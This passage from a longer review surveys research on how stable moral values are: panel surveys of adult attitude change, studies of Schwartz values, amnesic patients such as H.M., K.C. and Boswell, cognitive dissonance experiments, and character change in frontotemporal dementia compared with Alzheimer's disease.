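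These studies suggest that people treat a record of their earlier opinion as a reason to hold that opinion. An accurate record should therefore make someone less likely to drift, and a false one can push them towards a new view, especially if they have to defend it. Ordinary misremembering, by contrast, usually brings the remembered view closer to the present one, which gives people a reason to stay where they are now. It probably hides past drift more than it causes further drift. A one-week follow-up is too short to show whether shifts of this kind accumulate.

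### How much change lasts in adults

Sociologists have tried to measure the overall result by questioning the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how person $i$ answers a question at time $t$. In the active updating model, the answer is the previous answer plus whatever has influenced the person since:

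$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + \nu_{it}.$$

In the settled dispositions model, the person has a fixed tendency $U_i$, and each influence $\nu_{it}$ affects only one answer:

$$y_{it} = U_i + \nu_{it}.$$

Active updating is cumulative change, while settled dispositions resemble the earlier model with a pull.

With three interviews, the two models lead to different predictions. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than their first answer does. If they are settled, the first and second should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

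$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \phi\beta\,y_{i2} + (1-\phi)\beta\,y_{i1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how predictable the third answer is from the other two, and $\phi$ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. A $\phi$ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 indicate more updating. They applied this to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014.

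About 40 per cent of the questions showed no evidence of updating, and for most questions $\phi$ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. One question, which showed more updating than three quarters of the others, was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have repeated their second answer at the third interview. 147 did, which leaves evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample.

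Some of the exceptions reflect outside events more than people's values. Confidence in the executive branch of the government had the highest $\phi$, but mainly because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between two of the interviews. Changes were also more likely to last when something outside the person helped maintain them. A person who starts going to church makes friends there, and a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. All six questions on gay rights showed updating, during years when political leaders were publicly changing their positions. Younger adults updated more on some questions, including whether people can be trusted, where the evidence of updating disappeared after age 30.

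*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) analysed the same questions with a different statistical method, treating each of the survey's three panels separately. Of the 536 resulting datasets, 71 per cent favoured settled dispositions, 16 per cent favoured active updating, and the rest were inconclusive. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar favoured updating in all three panels.

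Four years may be too short. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six longer-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures. His model gave each person their own baseline and their own steady rate of change. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model fitted best on 297 of the measures, the settled dispositions model on 112, and the active updating model on none. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, a person who kept moving in one direction for fifty years would end up about a third of a standard deviation from where they began.

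Both sides had found that most attitudes change a little, so Edelmann and colleagues asked how much these changes contribute to the differences between people. They combined the American survey with Lersch's six panels, 609 questions in all, and set aside variation that looked like noise or temporary fluctuation. For the median question, change within people during the survey accounted for 9.4 per cent of the remaining variation, and stable differences between people accounted for the rest. The highest share for any question was 26 per cent. The share tended to be highest for questions about life satisfaction, personal finances or particular leaders, and was very low for those about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties.

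These figures do not show that adult experience matters little over a lifetime. The stable differences between people include the effects of everything that happened to them before the first interview, which for a woman who joins a panel at fifty includes thirty years of adult change. In Kiley and Vaisey's test, measurement error also makes people look more settled than they are, because misreading a question can produce the same pattern of answers as a temporary change of mind.

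Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans with and without a university degree. On more than 80 per cent of the 183 American questions, lasting change played a smaller role among graduates. Education is a poor proxy for intelligence, but this result does not support the idea that more thoughtful people revise their values more often.

### Studies of basic values

Most of these surveys ask about attitudes to particular issues, which may change while the values behind them stay the same. Psychologists who study values directly often use Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten broad values, such as benevolence, security, power and stimulation (novelty and excitement). A common measure of a value's stability is the rank-order correlation, which equals 1 if people ranked by how much they care about that value stay in exactly the same order over time.

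Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, seven times over twelve years. The average correlation between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, was 0.53, and the correlation between the first and last was 0.44. If each survey's answers had depended only on those in the previous survey, with no measurement error, the correlation between the first and last would have been about 0.02 (0.53 to the sixth power). Most of the disagreement between consecutive surveys must therefore have been noise or temporary change. The twelve-year correlation was lowest for the youngest generation, at 0.34, and highest for the baby-boomers, at 0.47.

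Other studies found more stability. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*) surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times at four-year intervals, and found average correlations of 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016, *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*) followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and found their priorities highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values (such as tradition and security) peaked at age 50 and then declined. The lower Dutch figures may partly reflect cruder measurement. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*) could base some values on only one or two questions from a Dutch panel.

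Rank-order correlations cannot detect a change that everybody shares. If all 1,599 people had come to care more about security by the same amount, every correlation would have been the same. Kiley and Vaisey's method has the same limitation. Leijen and colleagues therefore also estimated how the importance of each value changed over time. For a woman of the youngest generation without higher education, their estimates imply that the importance of stimulation fell by about 0.55 points in twelve years, roughly 0.7 of the initial standard deviation between people. That is much faster than the average in Lersch's panels. In the oldest generation, they found no significant change in stimulation.

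It is less clear whether this happened because of the participants' age or when they were born. Leijen and colleagues think both matter. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 over eleven years and found few differences between birth cohorts. If age is the main cause, the young people whose values changed most in these surveys will probably see them stabilise, much as their parents did.

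## Moral character and attitude change in people with amnesia

Most people in these long-term surveys could presumably remember their own past, so the surveys cannot show how much the stability of their values depends on memory. Studying people with anterograde amnesia is a rough way to find out. They usually have damage to the hippocampus, a structure in each temporal lobe of the brain, or to regions connected to it, but much of the rest of their thinking is intact. If values depend on memories of particular events, amnesia might weaken a person's established values or freeze them as they were at the time of the injury. These possibilities need separate evidence, because someone could keep all her existing values and still be able to acquire new ones.

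### Character without new memories

The best-known amnesic patient is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side, to treat his epilepsy. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reports that afterwards he could not learn to recognise carers who attended to him several times a day, or find his way to the bathroom.

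The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who studied Molaison for decades, credited him with "high moral standards" and described his altruistic behaviour. McCormick and colleagues quote these remarks but treat them as anecdotes. Corkin also told MIT News in 2013 that he had a sense of self, values and a wonderful sense of humour. He knew that he was helping scientists and was eager to take part in their studies.

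This is good evidence that a man who formed almost no new memories could be decent and helpful for half a century. It is weaker evidence that his values stayed the same, because nobody measured them before the operation and Corkin met him only afterwards. Molaison led a sheltered life, with his family and later in a nursing home, where few events would have tested his standards. Researchers are also more likely to spend decades with a pleasant patient than with a hostile one, so the famous cases may give too favourable a picture.

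The Canadian patient K.C. did change after a motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides, leaving him unable to relive any event from his life. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) describes him as very polite, cooperative and friendly, but somewhat tranquil and reserved, whereas he and others remembered his earlier self as a thrill-seeking extrovert. His injuries extended well beyond the hippocampus, to regions including the amygdala (important for emotion) and the thalamus, so memory loss may have had little to do with his new calm.

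The case of a second patient, D.A., suggests the same. Encephalitis in 1993 damaged his hippocampus, amygdala and part of his frontal lobes, and left him with marked amnesia. Yet he remained warm and gregarious, and used humour to compensate for what he forgot.

Davidson and colleagues mainly studied friendship. K.C. had made no new close friends in the three decades since his accident, and D.A. had made one in two decades. Family members made up at least 80 per cent of each man's close relationships, compared with an average of 49 per cent in a group of healthy older men. New friends are a common source of new values, so a small and familiar circle may have helped keep the men's values stable, separately from any effect of their brain damage.

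Both men, like Molaison, had formed their characters before they lost their memory, but a third patient, H.C., never developed normal episodic memory, probably because of a lack of oxygen when she was a week old. At 23 she had average intelligence, had finished high school and a year of college, and was engaged to be married. Davidson and colleagues describe her as agreeable and even-tempered. They did not measure her values, but her case makes it hard to argue that a person needs normal memory of events to develop a recognisable character.

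### Knowing one's own traits

People with amnesia can also know what they are like without remembering what they have done. In *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (1996), Stanley Klein, Judith Loftus and John Kihlstrom studied W.J., a first-year university student with temporary amnesia after a head injury. In her first test, five days after the injury, she could recall nothing that had happened to her in the previous six months, which included her whole first semester, according to the review *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*.

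The researchers asked her to rate how well various trait words described her, and asked again after her memory had recovered. The two sets of ratings agreed closely. Although she could not recall a single event from university during the first test, she knew what she had been like there. This differed from what she had been like at school, so her knowledge of herself had been updated as she changed.

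W.J. may have stored a summary of her traits in semantic memory. The review's title suggests another possibility, that people can work out their traits by introspection. For instance, someone asked whether she is shy might imagine walking into a party and notice how she feels. Her self-knowledge would then depend on her dispositions themselves, and she may have no stored summary.

W.J.'s memories came back, so they must have still been in her brain during the amnesia and could have influenced her answers without her noticing. K.C.'s amnesia was permanent. Endel Tulving reported in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Individual Is Represented Abstractly* (1993) that K.C.'s ratings of his own traits agreed well with his mother's ratings of him as he was after the accident. He knew about his new personality, though he could not recall any occasion when he had shown it.

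Feelings about one's own conduct are closer to values than traits such as shyness are, since shame and regret are part of how people hold themselves to a standard. An abstract for a talk at Washington University in St. Louis cites evidence of pride, shame and regret in people with episodic amnesia. The talk was on work with Shayna Rosenbaum, one of the researchers who studied K.C. The evidence casts doubt on the idea that such emotions require memories of particular past events.

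### Moral dilemmas after hippocampal damage

Experiments on moral judgement are less reassuring than the case histories. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, compared five men with amnesia, aged 27 to 70, with 11 healthy men of similar age and intelligence. An autoimmune disease had damaged the hippocampus on both sides of the patients' brains, and scans found no consistent damage elsewhere.

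The patients and healthy men read 50 short scenarios and said what they would do. In 13 of them, the choice was usually whether to personally kill someone to save several others. In one, a submarine captain has too little oxygen for the whole crew and can save the rest only by shooting a man who is already dying. The patients accepted the harmful act in 33.8 per cent of these dilemmas, and the healthy men in 65.0 per cent.

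The two groups gave similar answers on the other scenarios. They were about equally willing to do things such as keep the cash from a rich man's lost wallet. None of the patients, and almost none of the healthy men, would do things such as leave an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats.

After the test, the healthy men typically said they had felt horror at the killing, pictured the scene in detail and then thought about the lives they would save. Several formed rules as they went along, for example that killing was excusable if the victim was already dying. Most of the patients said they followed a gut feeling against harming anyone, and they tended not to picture the scenes. McCormick and colleagues infer that damage to the hippocampus makes it harder to imagine the people who would survive, so the patients' judgments follow their horror at the killing.

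They support this with measurements of skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal and was higher in the patients. But it was higher for every kind of scenario, including one about which field path to take to harvest more turnips. The patients may simply have found the whole session more stressful. Their relatives reported that the patients had become more easily overwhelmed since their illness.

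In an earlier study that used the same dilemmas, six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, accepted the harmful act 70.5 per cent of the time. So brain damage in general doesn't explain why the five men with hippocampal damage were reluctant to accept it. But nobody had given them these dilemmas before they fell ill, and in such a small group, one or two men who had always been strict about killing would noticeably shift the average.

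Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, found no such reluctance in their amnesic patients. McCormick and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The brain damage in Craver's patients extended beyond the hippocampus and may have reached the amygdala, which could have dulled their emotional reactions. Craver and colleagues also asked what was morally acceptable rather than what the participant would do, and people may judge acceptability with less emotion. Because the studies differed in both respects, comparing them cannot settle which reason is right.

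In a third experiment, Croft, Duff and colleagues (2010, *Detestable or marvelous?*) asked participants to judge the moral character of strangers, showed them scenarios in which the strangers behaved well, badly or neutrally, and then asked them to judge again. Patients with hippocampal damage changed their judgements most, and patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage changed them least. The hippocampal patients' results suggest that amnesia does not stop people from changing their moral judgements of others.

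Croft and colleagues propose that the prefrontal region gives moral information its emotional weight, while the hippocampus supplies the context needed to interpret it. Suppose a participant learns that a man took a bicycle from outside a shop, and that the bicycle was his own, stolen the week before. If the participant keeps the bad impression but forgets the explanation, they will think worse of the man than the facts justify. Poor memory can therefore make a change of judgement larger. However, the experiment concerned opinions of strangers, which can change a lot while a person's own standards stay the same.

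### Why ordinary conduct can stay the same

Damage to a man's memory could lead him to answer moral dilemmas differently from other people even if he is courteous and cooperative, because courtesy and dilemmas make different demands. Davidson and colleagues point out that people with amnesia keep their general knowledge of how to treat others and can hold a simple conversation as long as nothing distracts them. For example, a man who has said thank you for thirty years can keep saying it without recalling any particular occasion when he said it before.

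Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, argue that the hippocampus matters most when a person has to combine pieces of information in a new way. They suggest that people without it fall back on general rules. Their example is a host who pours wine for everyone, whatever each guest likes to drink. The host is still being kind, and a visitor who didn't know the guests' preferences would notice nothing wrong. Rubin and colleagues add that the standard clinical tests of mental flexibility do not always detect this kind of problem.

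The submarine dilemma is unfamiliar and violent, and people have no habits to guide them in it. It also forces a choice between two values that nearly everyone holds, not killing and saving lives. A patient who cannot easily picture the crew reaching the surface may give saving lives less weight in that case, though he cares about it as much as ever. His answer would then differ because of a limit on his imagination. In frontotemporal dementia, by contrast, everyday conduct can change greatly while memory is still fairly good.

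### Forgetting a choice but keeping the preference

The evidence so far mostly concerns whether established values survive. In 2001, a simple experiment with art prints also seemed to show that attitudes can change without memory of the cause.

The experiment came out of the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. He argued that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and often change the attitude to fit the action. For example, someone who has just chosen between two equally attractive kettles will tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. This seems to require remembering the choice, since people who forgot it would have no action to fit their attitudes to.

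Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues tested this in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001) with 12 patients with amnesia and 12 healthy people of similar age. Half the patients had damage to the medial temporal lobes, and half had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. Each participant ranked 15 small art prints in order of preference. They then chose which of two pairs they would rather hang at home, the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th or those they had ranked 6th and 12th. After a few minutes of naming foreign cities as a distraction, they ranked all the prints again.

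Among the healthy participants, the chosen prints rose in the rankings and the rejected ones fell, widening the gap between them by an average of 1.98 places. Among the patients, the gap widened by 2.33 places. Yet the patients correctly identified which prints they had chosen and which they had rejected only 44 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 91 per cent for the healthy participants. A second set of prints, which had similar ranks but which participants did not have to choose between, hardly moved in either group.

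Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can change an attitude to fit an action without remembering the action. They acknowledged that the attitude might have changed at the moment of choice, while the patients still had the prints in mind. Even in that case, the new preference would have outlasted the memory of the choice.

M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen explained in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this design can produce a wider gap even when nobody's preferences have changed. Rankings are noisy, and a choice gives further evidence of what a person liked all along. Suppose a woman's settled taste would put a beach scene fifth and a portrait seventh, but on the first ranking she happens to put the portrait sixth and the beach scene seventh. When offered a choice between them, she follows her settled taste and takes the beach scene. Her second ranking also matches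 that taste, with the beach scene fifth and the portrait seventh. The chosen print has risen two places and the rejected one has fallen one, although her taste has not changed.

The second set of prints does not rule this out, because without a choice there is no extra evidence about which prints the person really preferred. The criticism is especially damaging for the study of amnesia because an illusion that comes from noisy rankings requires no memory. Patients should therefore show it about as strongly as anyone else, which is what Lieberman and colleagues observed.

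*Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (2018) explains that researchers can correct for the problem by having participants in a control condition give both ratings before they choose. The choice cannot have influenced these earlier ratings, so any widening in that condition is an artefact. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, took the criticism into account and still found preference change, but linked it to memory of the choice.

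*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017), a later study by several of the same researchers, reported that preferences changed only for items that participants correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. The study also included amnesic patients, whose preferences, contrary to the 2001 result, did not change for items they had forgotten.

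The direction of cause and effect is not quite certain in these data. Someone who has forgotten a choice may guess that they chose whichever item they now prefer. That guess will be right more often for items whose ratings moved in the expected direction, so memory and preference change could appear together even if neither caused the other. Comparing the results with the control condition should remove some of this bias, because people can make the same guess there. The later experiments are better designed than the 2001 study, whose result is no longer sound evidence that attitudes change without memory.

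If Chammat and colleagues are right, remembering a choice strengthens the preference behind it, and forgetting the choice makes the preference easier to reverse. *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* (2018) reports that people who misremembered which painting they had first chosen were much more likely to switch later. But they may have cared less about the choice from the start, which would explain both the forgetting and the switching. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people shown a false record of their answer later shifted their opinion towards it, also fit this account. Remembering what one chose or said would then slow some changes of mind and make others possible.

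### Feelings that outlast their cause

Studies of emotion provide better evidence of change without memory. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his hand and pricking an amnesic woman when they shook hands. When he next offered his hand, she pulled hers back, although she did not remember the pin.

Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported a more careful test in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence Does Not Require Structures in Hippocampal System or Amygdala* (1993). Their patient, known as Boswell, had severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides, and could not learn to recognise anyone new. Over several days he repeatedly met three people. One was always kind to him and gave him treats, another gave him tedious tasks and refused his requests, and the third was neutral. Later the researchers showed him photographs and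 asked whom he would go to for a treat. He picked the kind person far more often than chance, though he said he did not know any of them.

In *Sustained Experience of Emotion after Loss of Memory in Patients with Amnesia* (2010), Feinstein, Duff and Tranel showed sad film clips to five patients with hippocampal damage. The patients soon forgot most of what they had seen but stayed sad well after that. Happy films had a similar effect. Mood often affects judgement and conduct in people without amnesia, so a sad film might influence a patient's next decision even though he could not say why he was sad.

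A mood that passes within the day is not a change in values. Boswell's preference is a better candidate because it outlasted the meetings that produced it and could guide whom he trusted. It also appears to have built up over repeated meetings, so later kindness presumably added to the effect of earlier kindness. Because something in him carried over from one meeting to the next, a person with amnesia is an imperfect match for a language model with a full reset.

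However, Boswell could not build on his preference as the young vegetarian built on her decision about meat. To extend that decision to milk, she needed a conclusion she could state and apply to a new case. Boswell could not explain why he liked the kind man or check whether the man still deserved it. If the man turned out to be a thief and a nurse warned Boswell, Boswell might well forget the warning and still like him.

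These findings come from very few people. Boswell was a single patient, McCormick and colleagues tested five, and the study of art prints tested 12, six with one disease and six with another. The studies may not be independent, because Duff co-wrote the ones led by Croft, Craver and Feinstein, and researchers tend to test the same rare patients repeatedly. Few of the patients had damage confined to one structure, and Boswell, K.C. and D.A. had damage to both the amygdala and the hippocampus.

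Even so, a few clear cases can refute a universal claim. The cases of Molaison, K.C. and H.C. make it very unlikely that people need normal episodic memory to have a stable, considerate character, and Boswell learned which people to approach even though he couldn't recognise them. Episodic memory is therefore not the only thing that carries people's values, or changes in them, from one day to the next. It is unclear how much people's values drift over the years without episodic memory, because the case histories rely on impressions and the experiments lasted from an hour to a few days. A direct test would be to ask people with amnesia the same moral questions every year, as researchers do in long-running surveys of the general population.

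## Changes of moral character in dementia

People with amnesia can lose nearly all new memories and still be courteous and considerate. Some people with dementia, by contrast, remember what they did yesterday but have started stealing from shops or no longer care when a relative falls ill.

Dementia is a lasting decline in mental abilities that interferes with daily life. Its most common cause, Alzheimer's disease, usually damages the hippocampus and neighbouring regions first, so the early signs tend to be repeated questions and forgotten conversations. Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia starts further forward in the brain, and its early signs are changes in how a person treats others. Comparing the two diseases is a rough test of how far moral character depends on memory.

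### What frontotemporal dementia damages

Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that destroy tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. According to Scientific American's *When Character Crumbles*, it is the most common dementia in people under 60 and leads to death within roughly eight years. It is still rare, affecting about 15 in 100,000 people aged 45 to 64 by one estimate. The behavioural variant mainly changes conduct. In the semantic variant, people mainly lose the meanings of words, though their conduct often changes too.

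Viskontas, Possin and Miller, in *Symptoms of Frontotemporal Dementia Provide Insights into Orbitofrontal Cortex Function*, trace the first symptoms to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, and to a network that includes the insula, the striatum and the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes. These regions help people respond to reward and punishment. Someone with damage there may know that shoplifting is wrong but feel little of the unease that stops most people from doing it.

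Apathy is the most common first symptom, according to *An Evidence-Based Review of the Psychopathology of Frontotemporal Dementia*, and doctors often mistake it for depression. A man who rang his sister every Sunday for thirty years may stop. A count of offences would miss this change because he has broken no rule. Patients also develop a severe lack of awareness of their own decline early on, so researchers rely heavily on relatives.

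*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (Phan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the choices of 23 people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia and 20 with Alzheimer's disease. The two groups had similar scores on a general cognitive test. People who knew the patients well rated those with the behavioural variant much lower on concern for others (14.5 against 24.9) and on seeing things from another person's point of view (8.3 against 18.3).

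The patients then made 82 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The money always went to the patient, but the shocks were sometimes for the patient and sometimes for someone else. The researchers estimated each patient's aversion to harm, $\kappa$, from the equation

$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s,$$

where $\Delta m$ and $\Delta s$ are the differences in money and shocks between the two options, and $\Delta V$ is the difference in how much the patient values them. A patient with a $\kappa$ of 0 considers only the money, and one with a $\kappa$ of 1 considers only the shocks. After adjustment for age, sex and cognitive score, $\kappa$ for harm to others was 0.33 lower in the behavioural variant than in Alzheimer's disease.

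The patients' aversion to harm was also 0.32 lower when they would suffer it themselves, so they may have cared less about bad outcomes for anyone. The choices were hypothetical, since nobody received any shocks and the researchers did not pretend otherwise. Still, aversion to harm was unrelated to a rough measure of attention and mental control, which is some evidence against the view that these patients care as much as ever and only lack self-control.

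### How often patients break rules

The largest clinical series comes from a specialist centre in San Francisco. In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) searched the notes of 2,397 patients for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass". They found 204 patients whose criminal behaviour had begun during their illness, including 64 of the 171 with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, 24 of the 89 with the semantic variant and 42 of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease. Criminal behaviour was among the first signs of illness in 14 per cent of patients with the behavioural variant, compared with 2 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease.

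"Criminal" is used broadly here for conduct that might have led to legal trouble, including urinating in public. Police received reports about 20 per cent of all patients with the behavioural variant and 5 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease, in each case more than half of the patients whose behaviour counted as criminal. The circumstances also differed between diseases. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease took a pie from a grocery shop where, weeks earlier, staff had told her she could exchange one, and she said she had forgotten to pay. A 59-year-old woman with the behavioural variant visited the same private property every day because she enjoyed it, even after a warning that she would be prosecuted. Both of the Alzheimer's patients who trespassed had wandered onto the property in confusion, but only 3 of the 12 trespassers with the behavioural variant had done so.

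These figures could be biased in either direction. Families may send a relative to a specialist centre because of difficult behaviour, which would inflate the rates, or may hide embarrassing incidents, which would lower them. The figures are also somewhat circular, because doctors diagnose the behavioural variant partly from tactless or uninhibited conduct and loss of empathy.

A Swedish study reduces this last problem by using diagnoses confirmed by examining brain tissue after death. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, reviewed the full medical records of 220 patients and found criminal behaviour in 42 per cent of those with frontotemporal dementia and 15 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. But the reviewers knew each patient's diagnosis as they read, and all the patients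 had attended a specialist clinic.

National registers avoid referral bias. *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline* (Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues, 2025) linked medical and police records for 92,189 Finns with dementia. Its counts imply that 13 per cent of patients with frontotemporal dementia had a police-recorded crime in the four years before diagnosis, compared with 5 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease.

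| Source of records | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco clinic notes | 64 of 171 (37%), behavioural variant only | 42 of 545 (8%) |
| Swedish records, autopsy-confirmed | 50 of 119 (42%) | 15 of 101 (15%) |
| Finnish police register, four years before diagnosis | 138 of 1,059 (13%) | 4,366 of 80,540 (5%) |

The Finnish percentages are not adjusted for age or sex, and the patients with frontotemporal dementia were younger and more often men, so the disease may not explain all of the gap. Police records also leave out much of what families see. But the records are a useful corrective to the clinic figures, because 899 of the 1,059 Finns with frontotemporal dementia had no recorded crime in the four years before or after diagnosis. Most of the recorded offences were minor.

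In *Criminal minds in dementia*, Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025) pooled 14 studies and found average rates of criminal behaviour of 53 per cent in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia and 12 per cent in Alzheimer's disease. The studies defined criminal behaviour so differently that these averages mean little on their own, but the rate was higher for the behavioural variant in every comparison. Offending fell after diagnosis, perhaps because patients entered care, lost their driving licences or became too ill to offend.

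In the Swedish records, several patients with frontotemporal dementia could say, when asked, that what they were doing was inappropriate, but they carried on and made excuses. This observation matters more for values than any of these rates. The patients still knew the rule, much as they might still have known that Paris is in France. Values can show in both judgement and conduct, but in these patients the two no longer matched, so a questionnaire about right and wrong might not have detected a problem.

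### Changes in politics, religion and taste

Some patients also abandon commitments that they could keep or drop without breaking any rule. In *Neuroanatomy of the self*, Miller and colleagues (2001) examined 72 consecutive patients with frontotemporal dementia. A social psychologist read the patients' charts for dramatic changes in political, social or religious values and found them in seven patients.

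Newswise's *Researchers Discover Mind's Key to Self-Image* (2001), a press release about the study, describes two patients. An estate agent who had worn designer clothes and eaten in French restaurants began to prefer cheap clothes, gaudy beads and fast food. A 40-year-old man who had been self-critical, tight-fisted and puritanical about sex became easy-going, blamed his employers whenever they sacked him, and urged his children to adopt his new, uninhibited outlook.

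The worst damage was in the right frontal lobe in six of the seven patients and in the right temporal lobe in the seventh. Only one of the 65 patients without such a change had the worst damage in the right frontal lobe. The seven had relatively normal memory and language, so they probably did not give up their old convictions because they forgot them.

Researchers who take consecutive patients can't pick out the most striking ones, but these were still a specialist's patients. Miller began the research after noticing such changes in his own patients, and his clinic's charts may record them unusually well. Seven is also a small number, and the press release counts style of dress among the changes. The man's attempt to persuade his children is much better evidence of new values than a new liking for fast food, which is doubtful evidence.

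These changes are not clearly cumulative drift. A patient may move further from their old values as the disease gets worse, but there is no sign that one new conviction led to the next, in the way that the young vegetarian's view of meat led to her view of milk. The growing damage may have caused each change separately.

### When relatives see a different person

Relatives of people with dementia sometimes say that the patient is no longer the same person. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) investigated which symptoms lead them to think so. They used online support groups to recruit 248 family members and others close to a patient. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS, which mainly destroys control of the muscles, served as a comparison. About three quarters of the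 participants described a spouse or partner, and 79 per cent saw the patient every day.

Participants rated the severity of symptoms such as memory loss and how much the patient had changed on a list of traits since the illness began. The researchers used the 15 traits that other people had rated as most related to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 rated as least related, such as humour, creativity and energy. They called the second group "personality". Four other questions measured perceived identity, including whether the patient still seemed the same person underneath and whether they ever seemed like a stranger.

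Participants rated how much patients were still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Participants considered the three diseases about equally disabling in daily life, so general severity does not explain the difference.

To separate the symptoms, Strohminger and Nichols used structural equation modelling. This method combines related answers, such as the 15 moral ratings, into an estimate of one underlying quantity. It then estimates how well each quantity predicts the outcome when the others are held constant. With everything in standard deviations, their main result was roughly

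$$I = 0.73M - 0.01P - 0.03A + 0.15L + \dots$$

where $I$ is perceived change of identity, $M$ is moral change, $P$ is change in personality, $A$ is memory loss and $L$ is loss of language. The omitted terms, for depression, difficulty with movement and length of illness, were small and not statistically significant. Only moral change and language loss were reliable predictors, and the whole model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in perceived identity.

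Moral change was also the only reliable predictor within each type of dementia. Its coefficient was 0.80 in frontotemporal dementia and 0.52 in Alzheimer's disease (0.56 in the paper's text). In frontotemporal dementia, the researchers measured moral change by symptoms such as antisocial behaviour and reduced empathy.

Strohminger and Nichols overstate their result when they conclude that memory loss has no measurable effect on perceived identity. Their main model measured memory with one question but moral traits with 15 ratings, and noisier measurement tends to make a cause look weaker. In the Alzheimer's model, which used five questions about memory loss, the coefficient for memory loss rose to 0.28. That estimate was not statistically significant, but with 114 patients a real effect of that size could easily miss significance. They have much stronger evidence that moral change predicts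 perceived identity better than memory loss does.

The study measures how observers see a patient's identity and does not test the patient's moral character directly. The same person supplied both sets of ratings, so a wife hurt by her husband's coldness might rate him as less honest and also as more of a stranger. People who join support groups may be having an unusually hard time. The researchers also found that perceived identity accounted for the link between moral change and a worsening relationship, and that the reverse order explained the data less well. But they collected all the answers at once, so the data are weak evidence of what caused what.

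### Does a person with failing memory still have values?

Philosophers have also asked whether the earlier values of a patient with Alzheimer's disease should still govern their care. Much of the debate concerns Margo, a woman whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She read mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she painted the same picture again and again. She seemed to Firlik to be one of the happiest people he had known.

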